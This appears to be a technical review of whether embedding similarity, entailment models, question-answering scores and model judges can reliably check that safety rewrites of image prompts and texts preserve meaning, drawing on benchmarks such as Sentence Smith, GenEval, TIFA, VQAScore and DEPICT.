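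CLIPScore dropped on the badly distorted pictures from EraseDiff, so it is surprising that it did not reflect this damage. This may be because the subject was still recognizable. The editors also tended to add obvious markers of a country, such as flags and color schemes, which could raise the similarity to a prompt that names the country.

*Exposing Blindspots* also tested a measure that looks up the culture on Wikipedia and asks a model yes-or-no questions about the picture. Its scores fell along with the human scores. According to the paper's main text, it chose the same worst picture as the experts 83.7% of the time, but the detailed figures for the last round average about 67%.

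### What debiasing an encoder could remove

Another approach is to correct the encoder. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites SANER, a "societal attribute neutralizer" for CLIP. Whether neutralizing helps a verifier depends on what information remains.

Let s(x, y) be the average score of pictures showing a nurse of gender x against a prompt that asks for a nurse of gender y. Equal treatment of correct pictures requires

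s(man, man) = s(woman, woman)

To catch a changed gender, a verifier needs

s(man, man) > s(woman, man)

and the same with the genders exchanged. If an encoder contained no information about gender, all four combinations would score the same. Correct pictures would get equal treatment, but the score could never tell a female nurse from the male one the user requested. The test by Qiu and colleagues would also find no bias, because CLIPScore would be equally bad at recognizing men and women. A low bias figure therefore means little without the accuracy for each group.

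A better correction would depend on the prompt. Changing the person's gender should affect the score for "a male nurse" but not for "a nurse". In principle, a developer could remove gender only from the embeddings of prompts that don't specify it. This wouldn't solve the Viking problem, because a prompt about Vikings implies their likely ethnicity without mentioning it.

Developers could also keep the encoder unchanged and check the person separately, with a face classifier or a direct question about the picture. But classifiers have their own biases. In one comparison in *KG-FairDiff*, the FairFace classifier detected 395 fewer faces after rewriting than before. The paper attributes this partly to more varied compositions and partly to FairFace's weaker detection of non-Western faces. In the field hospital, a surgical mask could hide most of the nurse's face, so the check would need to allow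 "can't tell" as well as "man" and "woman".

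## Can a similarity threshold approve a rewritten text?

When a chat system rewrites an answer or an instruction, there is no picture to check, and the test that takes the least computation is to compare the new text with the old one. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that already does this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its "drift guard" checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the original instruction, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into one to administer it, yet its cosine with the original was 0.96.

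### How reversals can score higher than restatements

Frias compared how far two kinds of change move an embedding. A reversal changes what the text asks for, usually by adding or swapping a word or two. A restatement asks for the same thing in new words. Across 20 original texts and nine encoder setups, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal in all 180 comparisons. It moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far.

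Frias at first treated this as a main result, but a review of the study showed that the comparison was unfair because the reversals shared most of their words with the originals, while the restatements shared almost none. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the reversals changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Both results can be true because people tend to keep most of a text's words when they reverse its meaning and change most of them when they restate it. Frias measured overlap as the number of distinct words found in both texts, divided by the number found in either. The average was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. The nurse and soldier prompt follows the same pattern, with an overlap of 0.92 for the version that lost the "no", 1 for the role swap and 0.21 for the faithful paraphrase.

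An encoder that responds strongly to wording and weakly to meaning would produce both results. Suppose, hypothetically, that the distance between two texts (1 minus their cosine) is

0.4 × (1 − word overlap), plus 0.03 if the meaning is reversed

At Frias's average overlaps, a natural reversal has a distance of 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.142, and a restatement has a distance of 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376, more than twice as large. But if both have an overlap of 0.72, the restatement's distance is 0.112, which is smaller than the reversal's 0.142.

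With this encoder, accepting the full restatement requires a threshold no higher than 0.624. The natural reversal, with a cosine of 0.858, would then pass too. A threshold of 0.87 would separate faithful rewrites from reversed ones when they keep most of the words, and 0.61 would when they keep almost none, but no single threshold works for both kinds. In Frias's own data, the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap rewrites differed by a median of 0.26.

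The embeddings contain some information about meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The amount varies by encoder. With word overlap controlled, the chance that a faithful version scored higher than a reversed one ranged from 44% to 82%, where guessing would give 50%. The drift guard's encoder was near the bottom, at 54% on one task and 44% on the other. When Frias compared only reversals and paraphrases that kept most of the original words, that chance was 79% to 90% for the two best encoders.

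A similarity check might therefore be somewhat useful for a rewriter that changes only a few words at a time, if the developer chose the encoder and threshold for such rewrites. The evidence is thin because the controlled test has only 80 pairs of texts, all written by one AI model and labeled by one annotator.

### Moving the threshold

The drift guard missed all 56 bad rewrites partly because its threshold was too low. It approved every rewrite in the test, including the 15 faithful ones. Raising the threshold would help little because the cosine similarities overlap, ranging from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the bad rewrites and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the faithful ones. Even the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of which rewrites were bad, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on bad and faithful rewrites) of less than 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

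The score was close to chance on negated instructions, but it was nearly always wrong about weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and about changed quantities or units. Weakening an obligation or changing a quantity leaves almost every word in place. A chat system that softened a warning or altered a dose while rewriting medical advice would make this kind of error.

Frias also tried five thresholds found in existing software or recommended by vendors, from 0.30 to 0.95, with all nine encoder setups. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700. Frias audited four software components, and none of their test suites included a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings. This may be why their developers missed the problem.

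Many developers choose a similarity threshold of 0.8. LlamaIndex, a widely used software library, uses it in a component that grades answers. But 0.8 means different things with different encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

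Tacheny's remedy is to convert each encoder's cosine s to the human scale with a rising curve, such as

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b come from fitting the curve to rated pairs. After this calibration, a threshold of 0.8 gave similar results with every encoder. Between 79% and 86% of the accepted pairs had a human rating of at least 0.8, compared with 29% to 73% before.

Calibration makes similarity thresholds portable, so developers who use a threshold should probably calibrate their scores. But calibrating with a rising curve doesn't change which of two pairs scores higher. If the instruction to administer the drug scores higher than a faithful restatement before calibration, it will still score higher afterwards.

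A fixed threshold does catch gross failures. In *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), an AI system revised English texts written by Japanese students. In 55 of 3,830 sessions, the cosine similarity between two versions of the text was below 0.5. In most of these, the system had returned a refusal, a translation or a request for a proper draft instead of a revision. A safety rewriter can fail in the same way, and a low threshold can catch this with little computation.

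### Which changes fool sentence embeddings

Larger tests confirm that embeddings capture some meaning but often rank a text with a changed meaning above a faithful one. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, made one controlled edit to each graph, and turned the result back into text. They checked whether 29 embedding models placed the original sentence closer to a true paraphrase or to the edited version.

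The table shows how often the models got this wrong. The examples apply each edit to the nurse and soldier prompt, which was not part of the test.

| Edit | Example | Edited version scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "male" becomes "female" | 30.96% |
| Negation | The nurse does not treat the soldier | 29.17% |
| Role swap | The soldier treats the nurse | 20.84% |
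| Omission | The hospital disappears | 10.33% |
| More general word | "nurse" becomes "health worker" | 8.69% |

A random score would be wrong half the time, so the models' scores clearly respond to all five edits. The models did far better on role swaps than CLIP does when comparing captions with pictures. But choosing between two texts is easier than approving one on its own, and they still chose wrongly about 30% of the time on negations and opposites.

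The low rate for omissions shows little about rewrites that drop part of a request. Li and colleagues kept an edited sentence only if another model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Leaving out the hospital doesn't contradict a prompt that mentions it, so the filter would have removed most ordinary omissions. The ones that remained probably include unusual cases, such as a deleted "not".

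Word overlap also affected the results. Li and colleagues took their paraphrases from two collections, one that keeps most of the original words and one that keeps far fewer. All 29 models did worse on the second, with combined scores from 0.34 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.97 on the first. One version of MiniLM, the family of encoders that SPOT uses to find the nearest safe prompt, fell from 0.92 to 0.56. SPOT may therefore favor candidates that keep the user's words over ones that keep the user's meaning.

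Text-only encoders handle negation better than CLIP, but not well enough to rely on. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) added a "not" to sentences and compared the results with other sentences that people had rated for similarity to the originals. When people rated the other sentence nearly equivalent (0.8 or more), the encoders still placed the negated sentence closer to the original about 23% of the time. A rating of 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. For ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated sentence was closer 52% of the time, so the encoders score a negated sentence about as close to the original as a loose paraphrase.

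Longer texts make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. This is one example with one encoder, but chat answers are often much longer than that sentence.

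### Training an encoder to notice

Developers could train encoders on such edits, as researchers have done with CLIP. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tried this with four text encoders in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They started with 100,000 examples from a question-answering dataset and added about 24,000 pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but differ in negation, word order or spatial relations. The encoders learned to give the two sentences in each pair less similar embeddings.

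The training made all four encoders worse at search. Scores for ranking the right documents highly fell by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for the fourth. The gains were also uneven. Similarity fell clearly for negated and spatially reversed sentences, but sentences with swapped roles or properties still did not form a distinct group.

Part of the damage may come from how Ralev and colleagues set up the training. In each added example, the sentence that the encoder should treat as equivalent was an exact copy of the original. The encoder could therefore learn to penalize small differences in wording without learning which differences matter. The runs were also short, typically about four minutes each.

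A loss in search quality matters less for verification, because a developer can keep one encoder for search and use another to check rewrites. Ralev and colleagues recommend a similar split, with ordinary embeddings finding candidates and a separate verifier comparing them word by word. Their best verifier is a small neural network that reads a grid of similarities between every word in one text and every word in the other. It gave the altered sentences much lower scores than cosine similarity did. But the published scores for this test cover only altered sentences, so they don't show how many faithful paraphrases the verifier would reject.

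Ralev and colleagues also argue that every fixed threshold must fail on some pair of texts that differ by a slight edit, whatever the encoder. They take the proof from Kang and colleagues' work on CLIP, so it depends on the same debatable assumptions about how embeddings add together.

Cao found a cheaper repair, which leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation. For each entry k in the list of numbers, Cao calculates how much it adds to the similarity between a text and its paraphrase, subtracts what it adds to the similarity between the text and its negation, and averages the result over the training examples. If that average is v(k), the entry gets a weight proportional to

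e^(a v(k))

where a controls how strongly the weights differ. For eight recent encoders, this raised the average accuracy at choosing a paraphrase over a simple negation from 77% to 82%. On a harder test with three options, which mixes negations and opposites, accuracy rose from 59% to 74% with only 200 training examples.

Using a larger encoder is a less dependable fix. On the harder test, one encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 82% without reweighting, but another of the same size scored 59%.

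Even embeddings trained for factual accuracy may not produce similarity scores suitable for approving rewrites. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes embeddings trained to ignore style and respond to facts. In a standard set of sentence pairs, some second sentences follow from the first and others contradict it. The gap in average cosine similarity between these two groups shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. Some of this may be a change of scale, since all the scores moved closer to 1, but a developer who kept an old threshold would accept many more contradictions.

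### One hundred rewritten answers

Most of these tests use sentences that researchers altered on purpose, but Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, checked 100 answers that a language model had rewritten under instructions to keep their content. People read each original answer with its rewrite and decided whether both gave the same amount of actionable information. Gong and colleagues then compared these judgments with two automatic gates. One accepts a rewrite if the cosine similarity between the two texts' sentence embeddings exceeds 0.8. The other accepts it if a trained entailment model predicts that each text follows from the other.

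The paper reports only percentages, but just one set of whole-number counts for the 100 rewrites matches them. In that set, people judged 75 rewrites faithful and 25 altered.

| | Cosine above 0.8 | Entailment both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Precision (share of accepted rewrites that were faithful) | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Recall (share of faithful rewrites accepted) | 70.7% | 72.0% |
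| Faithful rewrites accepted | 53 of 75 | 54 of 75 |
| Altered rewrites accepted | 7 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The cosine gate's precision of 88.3% is high partly because most of the rewrites were faithful to begin with. The gate accepted 7 of the 25 altered rewrites (28%), though with so few altered rewrites, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. It also rejected 22 faithful rewrites. Accepting every rewrite would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the gate.

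Accuracy understates how useful the cosine gate can be, because it counts both kinds of error equally. The gate reduced the share of altered rewrites among those accepted from 25% to 12%. Losing 22 good rewrites may be acceptable for a system that can easily try again.

Trying again has a cost of its own, though. The system in the paper makes up to five new attempts when a rewrite fails its check. Suppose that a rewriter misunderstands a request and alters its meaning every time, and that each attempt independently has a 28% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is then

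1 − 0.72^5 = 0.81

In practice the attempts would resemble each other, so the figure is probably lower. But a threshold that accepts a large share of bad rewrites gives little protection against a rewriter that keeps making the same mistake.

Gong and colleagues conclude that entailment is the more reliable signal. Their data hardly support this, since the entailment check was right in only two more cases out of 100. Human labels are uncertain too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims had kept their meaning. One found a change in meaning in 4.7% of the judgments and another in 32.7%. Replacing a single annotator could easily change which of two checks ranks higher when they differ by two cases.

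### What an entailment check adds

An entailment check can show whether a rewrite added something or left something out, an advantage these totals don't reflect. Its result can depend on which text is checked against the other, whereas the cosine between two texts is the same in either order. The table shows what a perfect entailment check would find for the nurse and soldier prompt.

| Rewrite | Follows from the original? | Does the original follow from it? |
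|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| Role swap, lost "no" or changed gender | No | No |
| Leaves out "with no weapons in view" | Yes | No |
| Adds "during a storm" | No | Yes |

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a system that makes news less upsetting. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the same 800 short news texts in two modes. The first replaces sensational words with neutral ones. The second also adds a sentence of background to help the reader take the news calmly.

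| | Neutral wording only | Neutral wording plus background |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Follows from the original | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Neither follows nor contradicts | 3.0% | 68.6% |
| Contradicts the original | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Inoshita describes both similarity scores as high and attributes the gap in entailment to the added sentence, which the entailment model treated as new information rather than a contradiction. This explanation is convincing because the added sentence is the main difference between the instructions for the two modes, and contradictions remained rare. Inoshita could have confirmed it by deleting the added sentences and rerunning the check.

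The two modes score almost the same on cosine similarity, but most texts from one mode contain material that the original doesn't support. This system adds that material intentionally, but it would be a fault in a rewriter that should only remove something risky, as when OpenAI's rewriter added two people to a crowd of potatoes.

Inoshita checked only whether the rewrite followed from the original, not whether the original followed from the rewrite. The 95.1% therefore shows that the first mode rarely added anything, but not that it kept everything. For example, a rewrite that reduced a news story to "An event occurred" would pass, because it follows from the original.

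Entailment models also make mistakes. Frias replaced the drift guard's cosine with an entailment model and tested it on two sets of rewrites. On the first set, a faithful rewrite scored higher than a bad one 83% of the time. On the second, which came from a separate writing session, the figure was 53%, barely better than guessing. That set had only 10 faithful rewrites, so the true value could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. A gate that combined the cosine with word overlap had a similar drop, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.750 to 0.533. A developer who tested either repair only on the first set would have thought it worked.

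Some researchers already use entailment models to build their tests. *ALEE* (2026), another benchmark of altered sentences, discards an edit if the entailment model labels each text as following from the other, or if its confidence in entailment is more than 80% in either direction. Li and colleagues used a similar filter, and their human annotators agreed that at least 98% of the remaining edits had changed the meaning. But the edits were designed to change the meaning, so almost any filter would have produced a high percentage. This result doesn't show how reliably the model would catch a rare bad rewrite among many good ones.

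For safety rewriting, requiring entailment in both directions has the same drawback as aiming for closeness to the original prompt, since it would reject a rewrite that rightly removed something unsafe. The remedy for both is to compare the rewrite with only the permitted part of the request. Checking that everything in the permitted part follows from the rewrite would catch omissions, and checking that the rewrite follows from the permitted part would catch additions. If the rewriter has to substitute something harmless, such as a toy water gun for a gun, the second check needs an exception for the substitute.

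The system also needs a plan for rewrites that fail. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which rewrites informal claims before checking them against evidence, uses entailment, contradiction and similarity together and returns to the original claim if the rewrite fails. That default is sensible for fact-checking, where the original is harmless. A safety rewriter can't return to a risky original, so it has to try again, ask the user or refuse.

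## Do the scores and their replacements agree with human judges?

Much of the trust in CLIPScore comes from tests against human ratings of captions. In three sets of ratings, Hessel and colleagues found that it agreed with people better than any earlier measure they tried, even though it used no human-written captions for comparison and most of the earlier measures used several. But those ratings were of captions for photographs, while safety researchers use the score on model-generated images, sometimes to detect a change as small as a missing "no".

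### Captions for photographs

In one of these sets, experts gave 17,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (the caption is unrelated to the picture) to 4 (it has no errors). Hessel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of caption pairs that the score and the experts rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. CLIPScore reached 0.512, which would mean agreeing with the experts on about 76% of pairs if there were no ties. BLEU-4, an older measure that counts shared sequences of words, reached 0.308.

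A scale that starts at "unrelated" includes many easy comparisons, but another test separates these from the hard ones. People saw two captions and chose the one closer to a third caption that described the picture. CLIPScore made the same choice 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong, but only 56.5% when both were right. Choices between two correct captions can be fairly arbitrary, and even the best measures with access to human-written captions reached only about 65%. CLIPScore agreed with people 96.4% of the time when a person had written one caption and a machine the other, but only 70.4% when machines had written both.

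CLIPScore did well when a single noun in a caption was swapped, scoring the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. It did poorly on news photographs, where it agreed with people on 65% of pairs. METEOR, which compares a caption's wording with a reference caption, agreed with them on 93%. News captions often name an event or an organization that nobody could identify from the picture alone, and Hessel and colleagues advise against using CLIPScore on its own for such captions.

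Good agreement over a wide range of captions can also disappear over a narrow one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a score equals the true quality of the match plus random noise. Its correlation with quality is then

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_n²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality among the items and σ_n is that of the noise. If the two are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If the noise stays the same but the items vary only a quarter as much in quality, the correlation falls to 0.24. Four pictures of a nurse and a soldier in a field hospital vary much less than captions that range from perfect to unrelated, so the same score should agree with people less about them. This calculation is also generous to CLIPScore, because it assumes that the errors are random. With "no weapons", they tend to favor the wrong picture.

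### Edited and generated pictures

Wang, Saharia and colleagues (2022), in *Imagen Editor and EditBench*, tested CLIPScore on small differences. Each of the 240 images in EditBench has a masked region that an image model has to fill according to a prompt. The researchers took 10,000 pairs of pictures made for the same prompt, excluded pairs that people had rated equally, and checked how often the picture people rated higher also had the higher CLIPScore.

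CLIPScore scored the better picture higher 76% of the time for simple descriptions of the masked object, such as "a metal cat", but only 68% of the time for descriptions with several details. For prompts that described the whole image, the figure was 70%. These results are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but CLIPScore still scored the worse picture higher in roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs.

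Wang and colleagues also used CLIP's image embeddings to compare each new picture with a reference picture that fits the prompt. The resulting scores matched human judgments only 53% to 59% of the time. Safety papers that measure preservation by closeness to another picture may have the same problem, since many different pictures can fit the same prompt.

Averaging did not solve the problem when the systems were close in quality. A second test measured how often the score identified the best of four artificial systems, each a random mix of pictures from the real ones. It did so 39% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Among the real systems, CLIPScore ranked Imagen Editor first, as people did, but it ranked Stable Diffusion slightly above DALL-E 2, which people rated higher. It also gave Imagen Editor's pictures a higher average (31.5) than the reference pictures (31.0). Wang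 and colleagues recommend CLIPScore for tuning models but consider human evaluation indispensable.

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) came closer to testing a similarity gate, because it labels each picture correct or incorrect. An object detector finds the objects in the picture, and the system then counts them and compares their positions. To check a color, the system crops the picture to the object, replaces the background with gray and uses CLIP to choose the color that fits best. The replacement therefore still uses CLIP, but for a much narrower task.

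Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. They tested several versions of CLIP and favored CLIPScore by using the version that agreed best with people and the best threshold for each of six tasks.

| | All 1,200 images | 860 images with unanimous ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 83% | 91% |
| CLIPScore | 80% | 87% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 88% | |

The overall gap is small because results varied by task. CLIPScore was slightly better on single objects and colors but 22 points worse on counting. The test was also easier than real use as a gate, because all the prompts within a task follow one template, such as "a photo of" a number of objects. A gate for a safety rewriter has to handle prompts of every length and subject, usually with the same threshold.

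GenEval has become less accurate as image models have changed. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them (84%) to be right. The audit doesn't give an overall error rate, because it left out pictures that GenEval had passed and relied on another model's judgments. But it shows that GenEval's agreement with human judges, measured on pictures from 2023, may not hold for newer ones. GenEval's detector also has trouble with overlapping objects and clip art, and it recognizes only 80 types of object.

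### TIFA's questions

Question-based scoring can cover more kinds of detail. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, designed a method with four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3, splits the prompt into elements, such as an object, a number or an activity.
2. For each element, it writes a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question. For "three dogs", these could be "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?"
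3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The system discards any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A model that handles images answers the remaining questions from the picture. The TIFA score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

To compare TIFA with human judgment, Hu and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 800 pictures, with two raters per picture. The raters' agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, while CLIPScore's was 0.33. Part of TIFA's advantage may arise because raters were told to base their scores on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts.

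A correlation of 0.60 is also far from perfect, which matters because Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA as the standard for judging other scores.

One source of error is the model that answers the questions. On 1,029 questions, the best of the five models that Hu and colleagues tested gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time. Errors like these are a serious problem for checking a single picture. A prompt in TIFA's benchmark has about six questions. If the errors are independent and equally common for all pictures, the chance that a faultless picture gets six right answers is

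0.845^6 = 0.36

so a check that required all six would reject most good pictures. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the chance rises to 89%.

A developer could accept pictures with a high average instead, but a high average can hide a wrong answer to the one question that matters. *LogicVal* (2026) describes two ways to combine answers in Soft-TIFA, which scores each answer by the probability of the right answer instead of marking it right or wrong. The usual arithmetic mean measures how many details are right, and the geometric mean drops sharply if any one is wrong. Suppose that five answers about the nurse and soldier picture have a probability of 0.98 and the one about weapons has 0.02. The arithmetic mean is still 0.82, but the geometric mean is 0.51.

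Neither mean helps if the system never generates the right question. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), a later question-based method, generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which could refer to either person. On Winoground's swapped captions, TIFA's group score was 16.0% even with a strong answering model, about the same as random guessing. For the nurse prompt, the answers to "is there a nurse?", "is there a soldier?" and "is someone receiving treatment?" would all be yes even if the picture reversed the roles.

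### One question about the whole prompt

Lin and colleagues designed VQAScore to avoid splitting the prompt. The score is

P("yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

The model behind VQAScore processes the picture and the prompt together, instead of encoding them separately as CLIP does, so it can use the order of the words when it processes the picture. Using the probability of "yes" also reduces the effect of a bias toward that answer, because a biased model can still give "yes" a higher probability for the picture that fits. Lin and colleagues found this bias in LLaVA-1.5, which answered "yes" to 80% of DSG's questions about Winoground whose correct answer was "no".

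The table compares VQAScore with other measures on five sets of human judgments. For the first three sets, the figures show how often a picture that people judged to match its prompt scored higher than one that didn't, where guessing would give 50%. For the last two, they show how often the measure agreed with people about a pair of pictures. GPT-4V, a general model that OpenAI released in 2023, rated the pictures directly.

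| Human judgments | CLIPScore | TIFA | GPT-4V | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 49.1% | 73.4% | Not reported | 85.3% |
| EditBench | 60.6% | 67.8% | Not reported | 77.0% |
| COCO-T2I | 63.7% | 72.0% | Not reported | 85.0% |
| TIFA160 | 54.1% | Not reported | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 76.0% | Not reported | 74.0% | 84.0% |

On DrawBench, CLIPScore did no better than guessing. Its lead over GPT-4V on Pick-a-Pic means little, because that set has only 100 examples.

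CLIPScore's 60.6% on EditBench is also lower than the 68% to 76% that Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues compared pictures made for the same prompt, whereas Lin and colleagues pooled pictures from different prompts. CLIP's scores vary with the subject and wording, but the labels also differed, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. A similarity gate applies one threshold to every prompt, so the pooled figure is the better guide to its likely performance.

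### What newer models changed

VQAScore and the question-based methods improve when a better model answers the questions. *DEPICT* tested this in October 2026 with eleven models. The next table gives rank correlations with human ratings on 9,600 pictures from GenAI-Bench, 800 from TIFA160 and 955 from RichHF-18K. The CLIPScore and BLIP-2 figures come from earlier publications that used the same method.

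| Measure | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| BLIP-2 similarity | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| VQAScore with its original 2024 model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Soft-TIFA with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DEPICT with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The change is larger on the errors that CLIP misses. VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B had a group score of 75.5% on Winoground, compared with 8% for CLIP and 85.5% for crowd workers. On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs, it scored 84.7% and CLIP scored 39%. A developer who used VQAScore on the nurse and soldier pictures would have a good chance of catching both the role swap and the lost "no".

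Soft-TIFA, with the same Qwen model, scored 19.1% on those questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 2.6% when the right description was purely negative. It scores low because it treats "yes" as the right answer to every question. If the prompt forbids weapons and the system asks "are there weapons?", a faithful picture gets a "no" and loses points.

DEPICT fixes this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. Each question then scores

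a = v t + v′ t′

where v and t are the probabilities of "yes" from the picture and the prompt, and v′ and t′ are the probabilities of "no". Suppose that the model reads "no weapons in view" and gives "are there weapons?" a t of 0.02 and a t′ of 0.98. An unarmed picture with a v of 0.05 and a v′ of 0.95 scores

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93

and a picture full of rifles, with the two probabilities reversed, scores 0.07. Soft-TIFA would give the unarmed picture 0.05 and the armed one 0.95, so it would reward the same mistake as CLIP.

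This rule alone raised accuracy on the NegBench questions from 19.1% to 88.3%. The full method gives more weight to questions that the prompt clearly settles, then averages the result with VQAScore. Its lead over the best existing method was small, and among the three sets of human ratings it was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. The full method took about 0.49 seconds per picture, five times as long as VQAScore. Because one model supplies both answers, they may agree only because they share a false assumption.

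All these methods depend heavily on the model behind them. VQAScore's correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 across the eleven models. Newer models weren't always better, since Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.66 and its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.72. So a developer who replaces the model needs to retest the check and reset any threshold.

### Long prompts and world knowledge

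Agreement also depends on the prompts. *TIT-Score* (2025) found that CLIPScore was not reliably better than chance on long prompts. CLIPScore's averages still ranked Qwen-Image first among the image models, as people did, and gpt-image-1 fourth, where people ranked it third. A measure can therefore rank systems plausibly while being almost useless for judging single pictures.

*KnowVis* (2026) found that neither CLIPScore nor VQAScore agreed much with human labels on prompts that can be judged only with outside knowledge, like the one about Vikings. In natural science, formal science and human civilization, CLIPScore's rank correlations were 0.11, −0.12 and 0.22, and VQAScore's were 0.25, 0.04 and 0.19. Asking a model only whether a picture shows the prompt evidently doesn't make it work out what the prompt implies.

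The measures often disagree with each other too. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine of them on pictures from one image-generation project and found strong correlations only between closely related measures, such as two versions of DSG (0.88) or two versions of CLIPScore (0.61). Some disagreement is expected, because the pictures came from a few competing methods and variants of one system and may have differed little in quality. Still, the choice of measure can decide which system ranks first. *JoLT* bases its main claims about prompt-following on a user study instead.

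### General models as judges

A developer can also give a general multimodal model the picture, the prompt and some instructions, and ask for a rating. This is more flexible than a fixed set of questions, since the instructions can include context or ask for an explanation, but the rating also depends on the model's tendencies.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* tested one such bias, toward typical subjects. In one example, the picture should show an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong picture shows a cat, which is a more typical animal, and the wrong number of branches. Six annotators judged 900 pairs built this way. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct picture.

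| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

The pairs deliberately set correctness against familiarity, so these figures are lower than a judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures would be. The test also counts a tie as a failure, which penalizes a judge that gives many pictures the same rating. Even so, people had little trouble with pairs on which GPT-5 barely beat chance. The bias toward familiar scenes could matter for the nurse prompt. A male nurse is less typical than a female one, so a judge might rate the more familiar scene higher despite a wrong detail.

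The same study unintentionally tests text similarity. To check 8,225 sets of descriptions, the researchers embedded each prompt along with a correct description and a wrong one. The average cosine similarity with the prompt was 0.848 for the correct descriptions and 0.854 for the wrong ones. The paper cites these high values as evidence that the descriptions preserved the scene, which may be true, but they would not help anyone find the wrong ones. Rejecting every description that an entailment model flagged as contradicting the prompt would have removed about 49% of the wrong descriptions and only 2% of the correct ones.

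Newer judges do better on concrete questions than on how the parts of a picture fit together. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), five trained annotators and two model judges, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, answered questions about 200 pictures of visual metaphors. The model judges' balanced accuracy was above 83% on a picture's subject and meaning, but lower on how it combined the two halves of the metaphor. They still ranked the top five image models in the same order. Agreement between two models on a ranking is therefore weak evidence that either can check a single picture.

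If a judge's answer varies between tries or with small changes in the picture, a rewriter that keeps making the same mistake may eventually get it approved. Repeated attempts can also get past a text threshold.

### Ratings of safety rewrites

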